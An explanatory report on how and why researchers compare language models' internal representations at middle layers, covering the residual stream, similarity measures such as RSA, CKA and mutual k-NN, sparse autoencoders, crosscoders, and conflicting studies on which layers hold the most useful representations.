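# Why middle layers are used to compare the internal representations of language models

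## Layers, depth and what a comparison between two models measures

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts how it continues. It does this in a series of stages called layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called vectors. Researchers compare these vectors across models, most prominently to find out whether separately trained models organise their inputs in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that they do, and increasingly so as models grow. The comparison requires picking a layer in each model. Models have from about a dozen layers to over a hundred, and many researchers pick one near the middle. Whether that is sensible depends partly on what a layer's vectors contain and what a similarity score can detect.

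### From text to vectors

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then go through the layers in order, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

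Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it works on. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give of the architecture, each part takes its input from a running vector and adds its output back to it. They call this running vector the residual stream. After layer *l* it equals

x(l) = x(0) + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer l

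where x(0) is the token's starting vector. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. The vectors after layers 20 and 21 therefore differ only by what layer 21 added, and reading "the middle layer" means reading a running total halfway through. It does not isolate what the middle layer itself did.

Papers use the word "layer" differently. Elhage and colleagues count attention and the MLP as separate layers inside one block. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, use "layer" for the whole block and read the residual stream at its end. This report follows their usage from here on. A model's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector, or set of vectors, that the model produces for that input at that layer.

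A text of thirty tokens has thirty vectors at every layer, but most similarity measures need one vector per text. Researchers get one by pooling, which usually means either averaging the token vectors or keeping only the last one. In a model that reads left to right, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. Wolfram and Schein keep the last token. The choice of pooling method can determine whether a comparison finds alignment. Huh and colleagues averaged the vectors when comparing language models with vision models because the last token "did not show any strong alignment signal".

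### Why the numbers do not line up

When a researcher takes one vector from each of two models that have processed the same sentence, the vectors often have different lengths. Small models use hundreds of numbers per token, and large ones can use tens of thousands. Even when the lengths match, the seventeenth number in one vector has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) write in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that a dimension of one model's hidden state "has no counterpart in a second network".

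Each part of a layer takes its input from the residual stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another. If the whole vector space is rotated and all those matrices are adjusted to match, the model makes the same predictions from completely different numbers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters whose normalisation step they had changed so that no axis had a special role. A random rotation changed the model's test loss of about 3.02 only slightly, far less than retraining from a different random seed does.

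Trained models depart from this picture in one respect. Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to twenty times larger than any other, which should not happen if all axes are alike. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates out of 1,280. Elhage and colleagues ruled out several causes and suspected Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this suspicion, since models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead showed no special axes. The outliers do not show which coordinate in one model matches which in another, but they can dominate a distance calculation, and Huh and colleagues truncated values above the 95th percentile before comparing models.

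Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, when they wanted to compare two people's brains, or a brain with a computer model, without knowing which neuron corresponds to which unit. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes their solution, which is to measure the distance between each system's representations of every pair of inputs and then compare the two tables of distances. Both tables have one row and one column per input, however wide the vectors are.

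That leaves open which differences between two models a measure should disregard. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six kinds of change that a measure may disregard: reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting the space, scaling everything by one factor, shifting every vector by the same amount, applying any invertible linear map, and combining such a map with a shift. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure which disregards every invertible linear map gives the same score to all representations whose vectors have as many independent dimensions as there are inputs, which makes it useless for comparing them. Language model comparisons easily meet that condition. For example, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captions, and many models have vectors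 several thousand numbers long. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that a measure should disregard rotation and uniform scaling but stay sensitive to uneven stretching.

### RSA, CKA and mutual k-NN

Three measures are common in this literature. In the formulas below, each row of X is the first model's vector for one text, and the same row of Y is the second model's vector for that text.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the neuroscientists' method with little added. It takes the distance D between texts i and j in each model, for every pair, and correlates the two lists by rank:

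RSA(X, Y) = Spearman correlation of D_X(i, j) with D_Y(i, j), over all pairs i < j

RSA compares only the ranks of the distances, so its result depends on whether the two models order the pairs alike and not on how large the distances are. Rotation doesn't change the result either if the distance is Euclidean or cosine. The popular correlation distance (one minus the Pearson correlation of two vectors) is a slight exception, because it first subtracts each vector's average coordinate, which changes under rotation.

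Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works with inner products. First subtract from each coordinate its average over all the texts. Let K(i, j) be the inner product of texts i and j in the first model, and L(i, j) the same in the second. Then, summing over all i and j,

CKA(X, Y) = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, which runs from 0 to 1. CKA has the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues wanted, but it gives much more weight to directions along which the texts spread out widely. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating some features, or scaling them unequally, changes the raw CKA score, so two models can carry matching information and still score low. Raw RSA has the same weakness.

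Mutual k-NN looks only at neighbours. For each text i, let N_X(i) be the k texts closest to it in the first model and N_Y(i) the k closest in the second. The score is the average share they have in common:

mutual k-NN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k, summing over the n texts

A score of 1 means that every text has the same k neighbours in both models, and 0 means that no text has any in common. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score rises trivially to 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set. Mutual k-NN ignores the order of the neighbours within the top k and everything outside it. A high score also doesn't require the distances between texts to match across models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) contrasts this with the stronger agreement on pairwise distances implied by the idealised form of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. Huh and colleagues adopted mutual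 k-NN after CKA had shown only a very weak trend of alignment. They defended the switch by arguing that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

### A worked example

Take five short texts and two imaginary models, P and Q. To keep the arithmetic visible, let each model's vector have a single number, so that every text has a position on a line. Model P arranges the texts mostly by meaning. Model Q is more influenced by wording, and puts the two sentences containing "bank" side by side. With k = 2:

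| Text | Position in P | Position in Q | Two nearest in P | Two nearest in Q | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The river rose | 0 | 0 | B, C | B, C | 2 |
| B. Rain soaked the hills | 2 | 1 | A, C | A, C | 2 |
| C. The bank was steep | 3 | 6 | A, B | D, E | 0 |
| D. The bank raised its rates | 10 | 7 | C, E | C, E | 2 |
| E. Share prices dropped | 11 | 9 | C, D | C, D | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, a score of 0.8. All of the disagreement comes from text C, which is near the river texts in P and near the money texts in Q. On the same positions, RSA with plain distances gives 0.73 and CKA gives 0.80.

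Suppose both money texts move a hundred units further away in P, to 110 and 111. No text changes its two nearest neighbours and no pair changes rank, so mutual k-NN and RSA do not change, but CKA drops to 0.65. The two models have become less alike only if the size of the gap between topics matters to the person comparing them.

The 0.8 is also less impressive than it looks, because unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). Real comparisons use far more texts. Wolfram and Schein took 2,048 web texts and looked up the ten nearest neighbours of one of them, an announcement about ice-climbing training. Layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten, whereas by chance they would share about 0.05 neighbours on average. Many of these neighbours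 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The agreement was real, but it may rest on this shallow similarity, which the score alone would not reveal.

Two models can agree about which items are neighbours but not about the overall layout, or the reverse. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, built a version of RSA that gives extra weight to nearby pairs, and tested it on simulated data with twenty points in five clusters. Rearranging the clusters while keeping each one intact gave a local score of 1.00 and an ordinary RSA score of 0.14. Shuffling the points within each cluster while keeping the clusters in place gave a local score of −0.16 and an ordinary RSA score of 0.93. They then compared 16 real language models. On web text, ordinary RSA averaged about 0.53 across pairs of models, but only about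 0.10 when restricted to the smallest neighbourhoods. The models therefore differ to a large extent in which sentences they place close together, which a reader who saw only the 0.53 would probably not expect.

### Fitted maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

Instead of comparing tables, a researcher can learn a translation from one model's vectors to the other's and check how good it is. The simplest is linear regression, which predicts each coordinate in X as a weighted sum of the coordinates in Y. Its R² is the share of X's variance that the prediction recovers:

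R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Here B is the matrix of weights. This measure ignores any invertible linear change to Y, including uneven stretching. It is not symmetric, because predicting X from Y can work better than predicting Y from X. Procrustes analysis is stricter and allows only rotations and reflections, so stretching counts as a difference. Model stitching runs the first model up to some layer, passes the result through a small learned map into the later layers of the second, and checks whether the combined model still performs its task.

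A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on one layer's vectors to see whether it can recover a property such as a word's part of speech. It tests what information is available in the layer, not how the layer arranges its inputs. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that a classifier can separate the same two classes in many different geometries. Equal probe accuracy in two models is therefore weak evidence that their representations are alike.

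Single coordinates rarely mean anything on their own, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that are easier to interpret. An SAE is a network trained to express each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer model. Researchers can train an SAE on each of two models and try to match features instead of coordinates. The result then depends on how well the SAEs were trained as well as on the models, and each SAE covers only the layer it was trained on.

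### Four choices behind every score

A similarity score between two models depends on at least four decisions: which inputs to use, how to pool their tokens, which layer to read in each model, and which measure to apply.

The choice of inputs can change a comparison's result by more than the size of the effect under study. Khaous and Wisniewski showed this for speech models, where the acoustics of vowels provide an independent standard. Trained models matched the standard better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545 in RSA score. Using different vowel categories, but the same number of them, changed that gap by 0.146 on average. Their case is special because they grouped many recordings under each vowel. Most comparisons of language models treat each text as its own item, so they involve no grouping, but they still require a choice of texts.

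A layer's number alone is of little use for comparing models with different numbers of layers. Layer 20 is 63% of the way through Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, but only 25% of the way through Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80. Researchers therefore often use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. To get a single score, a researcher picks one layer in each model, called the anchor layer, and compares the two. Anchors at 50% depth would be layer 16 in Mistral-7B and layer 40 in Llama-3.1-70B.

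The alternative is to score every layer of one model against every layer of the other and arrange the scores in a grid, which Wolfram and Schein call an affinity matrix. For these two models the grid has 2,560 cells. Wolfram and Schein found the higher scores at similar relative depths, which lends some support to matching anchors by percentage. Huh and colleagues reported the highest score among the layer pairs they compared. Gröger and colleagues show that choosing the highest score raises the result even for unrelated models.

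The ice-climbing text's nearest neighbours depend heavily on the layer. Its ten nearest neighbours at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B included none of the ten from layer 10, although the model, texts, pooling and measure were the same. Agreement with Gemma-2-9B was again high, since six of the ten layer-30 neighbours were also among the text's ten nearest at Gemma's layer 40. A researcher who uses one anchor layer per model measures only one cell in such a grid of layer pairs, usually one near the centre.

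## How researchers choose the layer, and the reasons they give

Instead of the middle layer, some researchers use a layer at a fixed relative depth past the midpoint, the last or next-to-last layer, or the layer that scores best. Others compare a few preset depths or every pair of layers. Papers often include no more than a sentence about this choice.

### The rules in use

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, follow the midpoint rule. They use SAEs to look for features tied to emotions and prose style in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and read layer 15 of Llama's 32 layers and layer 20 of Gemma's 42. These SAE collections number layers from zero, so these are the 16th and 21st layers, exactly halfway through each model. The rule works for any model, and because it involves no search, readers need not worry that the researcher chose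 a layer for its favorable results.

They justify this choice by saying that the two SAEs have "comparable feature widths and depths". All their features come from these two layers, and their list of scope limits includes the small number of models and languages but not the single depth. When they steered each model's output by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream, Llama tended to name the emotion outright, while Gemma conveyed it through scene and imagery. This may be a real difference between the models, but it could also result from differences between the two layers or the two types of SAE.

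In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) chose a later point, about 85% depth, when they trained one shared dictionary of features for four models of roughly a billion parameters each. They call depth "a free parameter we fixed once rather than tuned", but mention that this depth is convenient because none of the four models has extreme outlier values there to distort a variance-based score. When they repeated the procedure at mid-depth, one model's features reconstructed another model's vectors with different accuracy, so the choice did affect the result.

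Wu and Khosla use the next-to-last layer in their main analyses and check other layers separately. The vector behind the last point in their layer-by-layer plots differs from the one in the main analysis by a normalisation step, so the two scores may not match.

The end of the model has one advantage that no other depth has, which is a theorem. Suppose two models give identical output scores for every input. Let h(x) and h\*(x) be their final vectors, and W and W\* the matrices that turn those vectors into scores. Then

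W\* h\*(x) = W h(x) for every input x

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that the final vectors must then be linear transformations of each other. Their conditions are that both vectors have the same length d, that the columns of each matrix are independent, and that the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions. One can then solve for h\*:

h\*(x) = A h(x), where A = (W\*ᵀ W\*)⁻¹ W\*ᵀ W

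and A is invertible. They also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree. The theorem does not cover middle layers, since two models could reach the same output through different intermediate steps. It also promises less than it might seem to. The matrix A can stretch some directions far more than others, and CKA, RSA and mutual k-NN are all sensitive to uneven stretching, so even identical outputs do not guarantee a high similarity score. Models with different tokenizers don't share a list of possible outputs in the first place.

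Other researchers test several layers and choose the one that works best. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) looks for a direction in each model's vectors that separates correct answers from wrong ones. It tests seven depths, from 60% to 90% of the way through the model, and selects the best using a fifth of the data, set aside for that purpose. The best depth was 65% in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 70% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 60% in Llama-3.2-1B. Unlike a fixed fraction, this method adapts to each model. But 60% was the shallowest depth tested, so the best layer of Llama-3.2-1B may be closer to the middle.

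The best layer also depends on the question. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains probes to predict how hard a problem is, and reports the highest score over all layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was 30.05 on average when the probe was trained and tested in the same language, but 15.67 when the languages differed. A researcher interested in language-independent content would therefore choose a layer near the middle of this model, while one interested in raw accuracy would choose a layer near the end. Gröger and colleagues showed that picking the highest of many scores inflates the result.

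One compromise is to fix several depths in advance. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compares ten pairs of models at set relative depths, from the embedding layer (the token vectors before the first layer) to the final layer. Agreement was very high at the embedding layer, but the paper discounts this because any two models that receive the same words will agree there to some extent. The result still provides a point of reference for the other depths, which a comparison at a single depth would lack.

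The full grid, which compares every layer of one model with every layer of another, as in Wolfram and Schein's study, is the only option that does not assume which layers correspond. Its drawback is the number of scores researchers have to interpret. Five models form ten pairs, so using one chosen layer per model gives ten scores. If each model has 32 layers, the full grids contain 10,240.

### The scientific case for the middle

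In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and gave three reasons for this choice. Residual stream vectors are smaller than those inside the MLP, so SAEs take less compute to train on them. Using the residual stream should also reduce "cross-layer superposition", in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. Finally, they thought the middle layer was "likely to contain interesting, abstract features".

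Only the last of these reasons is specific to the middle layers. The other two are reasons to read the residual stream at any depth, and the one about superposition seems, if anything, to favour a later layer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, reading it after layer 20 captures a feature that layers 15 to 18 build jointly, but misses whatever layer 21 and later layers add. A later reading would miss less. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features partly represented in later layers remain a problem.

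The researchers found the abstract features they expected. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images although the SAEs had been trained only on text. But all three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, used activations from the same layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the middle layer contains more abstract features than a layer at 35% or 70% depth.

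*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument while explaining why intermediate layers resemble brain activity more closely than output layers do. All layers of a model share the same architecture, training data and objective. The paper infers that differences between layers can come only from the build-up of abstraction from one layer to the next and the pressure on later layers to produce a prediction. It supports an account in which the model composes and abstracts in a first phase, then concentrates on prediction in a second, "output" phase.

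If this is right, the most abstract layer is where the first phase ends and the second begins. The argument doesn't imply that this point is at 50% depth, or at the same percentage in every model. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* starts from a similar premise, that early layers process syntax and later layers hold increasingly abstract meaning, but makes a different choice and searches only from 60% depth onward.

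Distance from the input is a separate reason for choosing a layer, and it matters more for comparing models than for interpreting one. Scores near the input may mostly reflect how each model splits and encodes text, which can make models look more or less similar. The shared vocabulary that *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* warns about raises agreement at the embedding layer. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) instead finds that Llama and Gemma encode properties of languages most differently in their early layers, and attributes much of this to their architectures and tokenizers. These differences shrink sharply with depth. This is a good reason to avoid early layers, but not to prefer middle layers to late ones, because the differences keep shrinking towards the end. The trend was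 also much weaker when the comparison used SAE features instead of raw vectors, so how much depth matters depends partly on the method.

### Crosscoders and the problem of corresponding layers

Crosscoders remove the need to match features between separately trained SAEs. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them as SAEs that read from several layers, or several models, and describe all of them with one list of features. For a given token, let a₁, a₂ and so on be the vectors at the chosen places. The crosscoder computes

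f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

and then reconstructs each vector from the same f:

aᵢ ≈ Dᵢ f + cᵢ

Here f is the list of feature strengths, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the remaining symbols are learned matrices and offsets. Each feature has a direction in each place, given by a column of Dᵢ. When the places are two models A and B, the lengths of the feature's two directions, d_A and d_B, indicate which model uses it:

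R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 means the feature belongs to A, a value near 0 means it belongs to B, and a value near 0.5 means the models share it.

Lindsey and colleagues first compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the version before the additional training that made it an assistant. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model. The researchers used the middle layer of each model and gave no reason for choosing it where they describe the experiment. Matching the layers was easy because the two models have the same architecture. For models that differ more, they warned that "we may not know what the analogous layers" are, and suggested a crosscoder that spans several layers of both models.

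The researchers tried this on three models of increasing size, reading ten evenly spaced layers from each. They recorded how strongly each feature appeared in each of the 30 layers, then summarised the patterns with four components. One component covered the early layers of all three models and another covered their late layers. The middle layers needed two, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger ones. The analysis covers only three models and the researchers call it very preliminary, but it suggests that models of different sizes have their most distinctive features in the middle layers. That could make those layers a good place to look for differences between models, though agreement there would be less likely.

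Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They used one layer from each model, described these as "the middle layers of each model", and gave no further justification. One comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The other paired layer 12 of 24 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (50% depth) with layer 16 of 36 in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B (44% depth). The training settings they list include no other depth.

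Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model alone. In the first comparison, they used this version to find a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying either feature changed that model's answers to match.

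Because the crosscoder compares one layer per model, "exclusive to Llama" means only that it did not find the feature in Qwen's middle layer. Qwen could compute something equivalent at 65% depth. Jiralerspong and Bricken check exclusivity by translating a feature into the other model through a separately trained linear map, but this map appears to connect the same two layers, so it would not rule out an equivalent at another depth. Earlier crosscoder work makes this somewhat less worrying. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on every layer of an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer, but many remained substantial across most of the model. A feature that peaks elsewhere may therefore still appear in the middle layer, though probably more weakly and in a different direction.

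### Cost and available tools

Practical reasons for using one layer are easier to document than scientific ones. Researchers usually train SAEs one layer at a time, and *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million tokens for each. Templeton and colleagues estimated that extracting all the features from all the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing power than training the model did.

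Crosscoders increase the computation needed to test every layer, because the number of possible layer pairs is the product of the two models' depths. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three Nvidia H100 chips to collect the vectors for each pair of models, and another day on one chip to train each crosscoder. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, which makes 1,152 pairs of layers. Training a crosscoder for every pair would take one chip more than three years. Labelling the features, which took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment, would also have to be repeated for each pair. A single crosscoder spanning all layers is more manageable, but in the 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that, at large computing budgets, it needed about twice the computation of separate SAEs to reach the same evaluation loss.

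These are weak reasons to report only a mid-depth score when the measure is CKA, RSA or mutual k-NN, because leaving out the other layers saves very little computation. A model computes all of its layers to produce an output, so a researcher can save every layer's vectors in one run. Each additional score then takes only some arithmetic on them.

Adjacent layers contain much of the same information, so sampling a few well-spaced layers is more efficient than sampling many close together. Poduval and colleagues found that a simple linear prediction from an earlier layer explains a large share of the variation in a later one, and that this share falls as the distance between them grows. It may therefore not matter much if the chosen layer is off by one or two, but an error of a quarter of the model's depth could matter.

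Many researchers download SAEs instead of training their own, so they can only choose from the layers those SAEs cover. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses public SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B it uses only layers 9, 20 and 31, roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Anyone comparing that model with Llama using the same SAEs is therefore limited to three depths, including the middle. A downloaded SAE may also have been trained on a different version of the model. Presa and de Oliveira, for example, applied an SAE trained on the base Llama model to the instruction-tuned one.

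Precedent probably also influences the choice of layer, although these papers do not list it as a reason. Adly Templeton was a lead author of both *Scaling Monosemanticity* and the crosscoder note, and Trenton Bricken co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* and the first cross-architecture study. All three papers use middle layers.

Researchers do not always use a mid-depth SAE when one is available. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) extracts SAE features at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Layer 31 is the midpoint, but the main experiments use layer 53, at about 85% depth. They also use layer 53 of Qwen 3.5 27B, which has 64 layers.

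## Whether middle layers hold the most useful representations

If middle layers hold the most abstract features, their vectors should also be the most useful for tasks such as sorting texts by topic or finding paraphrases. Researchers can test this by scoring the vectors from every layer of a model on the same tasks. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale, and several later studies respond to its results.

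### Beating the final layer

Skean and colleagues tested several kinds of language model, with tens of millions to billions of parameters. Pythia and Llama 3 process text from left to right and predict the next token. BERT processes text in both directions and is trained to fill in masked words. Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The LLM2Vec models are versions of Llama 3 retrained to process text in both directions. The researchers scored each layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten tasks involve classification, nine involve rating how similar two sentences are, six involve clustering, four involve ranking texts by relevance, and three involve deciding whether two texts match.

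On nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle of the model. The pattern held for all the architectures tested.

This is good evidence against using the final layer by default, but weaker evidence for using the midpoint, because "intermediate" here can mean any layer before the last. The comparison also favours intermediate layers because it sets the best of many layers against a single fixed one.

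A fairer test uses the same depth for every model. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, using nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers on 24 tasks in 31 languages. The residual stream at 60% depth beat the final layer in eight of the nine models, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. In the smallest Llama model it was 1.1 points worse, and the average gain over all nine was about 0.5 points. They chose 60% after seeing results on the same tasks, so even this small gain may be slightly overstated.

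Classification may understate how much depth matters, though. A trained classifier can give more weight to useful directions and ignore the rest, whereas search and similarity tasks use the distances between vectors as they are. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) compares bands of layers in Llama-2 on 14 tasks, using vectors from inside the attention step instead of the residual stream. Layers between 50% and 85% depth averaged 51.81, and those between 20% and 50% averaged 42.13. The two bands tied at about 41 on an emotion classification task, but on a search task about scientific claims the later band scored 54.29 and the earlier one 28.89. CKA, RSA and mutual k-NN also use distances or inner products without reweighting directions, so search and similarity tasks are probably a better guide than classification for comparing models.

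### Compression as an explanation

Skean and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers do well because they have discarded noise but still retain what matters. To measure this compression, they use prompt entropy, which describes how widely the token vectors of one text spread out. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the text's token vectors at one layer. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of ZZᵀ give the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along each independent direction. Prompt entropy is then

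H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

For a text with four tokens, H is 0 if the token vectors are identical, because all the length lies along one direction. H reaches its maximum of log 4, about 1.39, if the four vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other.

In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. The drop is larger in bigger Pythia models, later in training, and when the input repeats tokens. Skean and colleagues think that learning to predict the next token pushes the model to discard detail in the middle layers, which leaves vectors that are also good for other tasks.

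This explanation fits the other models tested less well. BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's is fairly flat across layers, yet in both models some intermediate layer still outperforms the last. This can therefore happen without strong compression.

A dip in entropy could also come from one unusually long vector instead of a general loss of detail. Suppose the four vectors at right angles keep their directions, but one becomes ten times as long as the others. H falls from 1.39 to 0.16, although no two tokens have become more alike.

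Skean and colleagues also scored the layers of five image models on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In four models (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer. Only AIM peaked in the middle, and it also had the entropy dip. AIM is autoregressive, meaning it learns to predict an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts tokens. The researchers conclude that autoregressive training causes the mid-depth peak, whatever the type of data.

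One autoregressive image model is limited evidence for this conclusion, and BERT is not autoregressive. The choice of images also seems to matter. Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 image models on 18 datasets and found that choosing the best place to read representations helped most when the images were unlike the training data. On a dataset of doodles, intermediate layers beat the final one even in DINOv3, which is not autoregressive. Corrupting the test images more severely also moved the best depth earlier.

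### A valley at 40–60% depth

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that a model's middle layers can be among the worst places to look for meaning. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two models trained to produce text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts).

Their main test checks whether a layer groups sentences by meaning or by wording. Each item has three sentences. The anchor might be "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", and its paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle". The third sentence, the distractor, changes "inside" to "outside", so it shares almost all of the anchor's words but has a different meaning. The researchers scale every vector to length 1 and count a success when the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to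 each other than either is to the distractor. For anchor a, paraphrase p and distractor q, the success rate at layer l is

SR(l) = (1/N) Σ 1[ D(a, p) < min( D(a, q), D(p, q) ) ]

where D is the Euclidean distance at that layer, N is the number of triplets, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is not. If the three distances came in random order, the rate would be one third.

The test used 4,752 triplets based on image captions and 125,000 based on factual statements in which the distractor names a different person or place. When the researchers averaged the token vectors, the success rate often dipped around the middle of the model and then recovered. When they used the last token's vector, the success rate levelled off or rose slowly across those layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and errors on the captions remained common even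 there. The embedding models were almost perfect on the factual statements but struggled with captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token each vector came from. The probes were very accurate in early layers, worst across roughly the middle half of the model, somewhat better after that, and worse again near the end. Scores on MTEB tasks did not show that meaning became clearer where tokens were harder to identify. Performance on classification, matching pairs, search and sentence similarity rose at first, dipped at intermediate depths, and then recovered. Clustering generally improved with depth, though unevenly, and reranking barely changed. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, but not consistently from the final one.

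Shared words are most misleading in the layers from which individual words are hardest to recover. Both can be true because two sentences with nearly the same words can have nearly the same vectors even if a linear probe cannot recover the words from them.

The researchers place this valley at 40% to 60% depth, where prompt entropy is lowest and begins to rise again. Skean and colleagues associate the same region with the best representations, while Rizwan and colleagues argue that the best ones come later, as entropy rises. However, entropy may not cause the valley, because the researchers found a similar one in an embedding model that reads in both directions, where entropy stayed roughly constant.

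### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies find that the final layer is often not the best, so finding the best layer at 85% depth could support both. Their findings differ on the midpoint.

The choice of tasks explains only part of this. Clustering and reranking, where Rizwan and colleagues saw no valley, make up 10 of the 32 tasks that Skean and colleagues used. The other 22 are of types where Rizwan and colleagues did see a valley, and several datasets appear in both studies. The studies also used different models. Skean and colleagues did much of their detailed analysis on Pythia models with at most a billion parameters.

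Odonnat and colleagues tested the same Llama and Gemma families as Rizwan and colleagues, also with averaged token vectors, but got a different result. Classification worked best near 50% depth in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, inside the supposed valley, and around 70% in Qwen3. These results came from a point inside the layer, just before the MLP, where a normalisation step gives the token vectors similar lengths. At 60% depth, reading the vectors at this point instead of at the end of the layer raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.1 points. In eight of the nine models, this gain was larger than the gain from moving from the final layer to 60% depth.

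The studies may disagree partly because they average tokens differently. Odonnat and colleagues leave out special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, and in their best setting they average vectors of similar length. Rizwan and colleagues' formula averages all token positions at the end of each layer. If one position had a very long vector in the middle layers, it would lower prompt entropy, as in the four-token example, and dominate the average for the whole text. That would fit the finding that performance dips with averaged vectors but only levels off with last-token ones. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain why the token-identity probes, which read one token at a time, also do worst in the middle.

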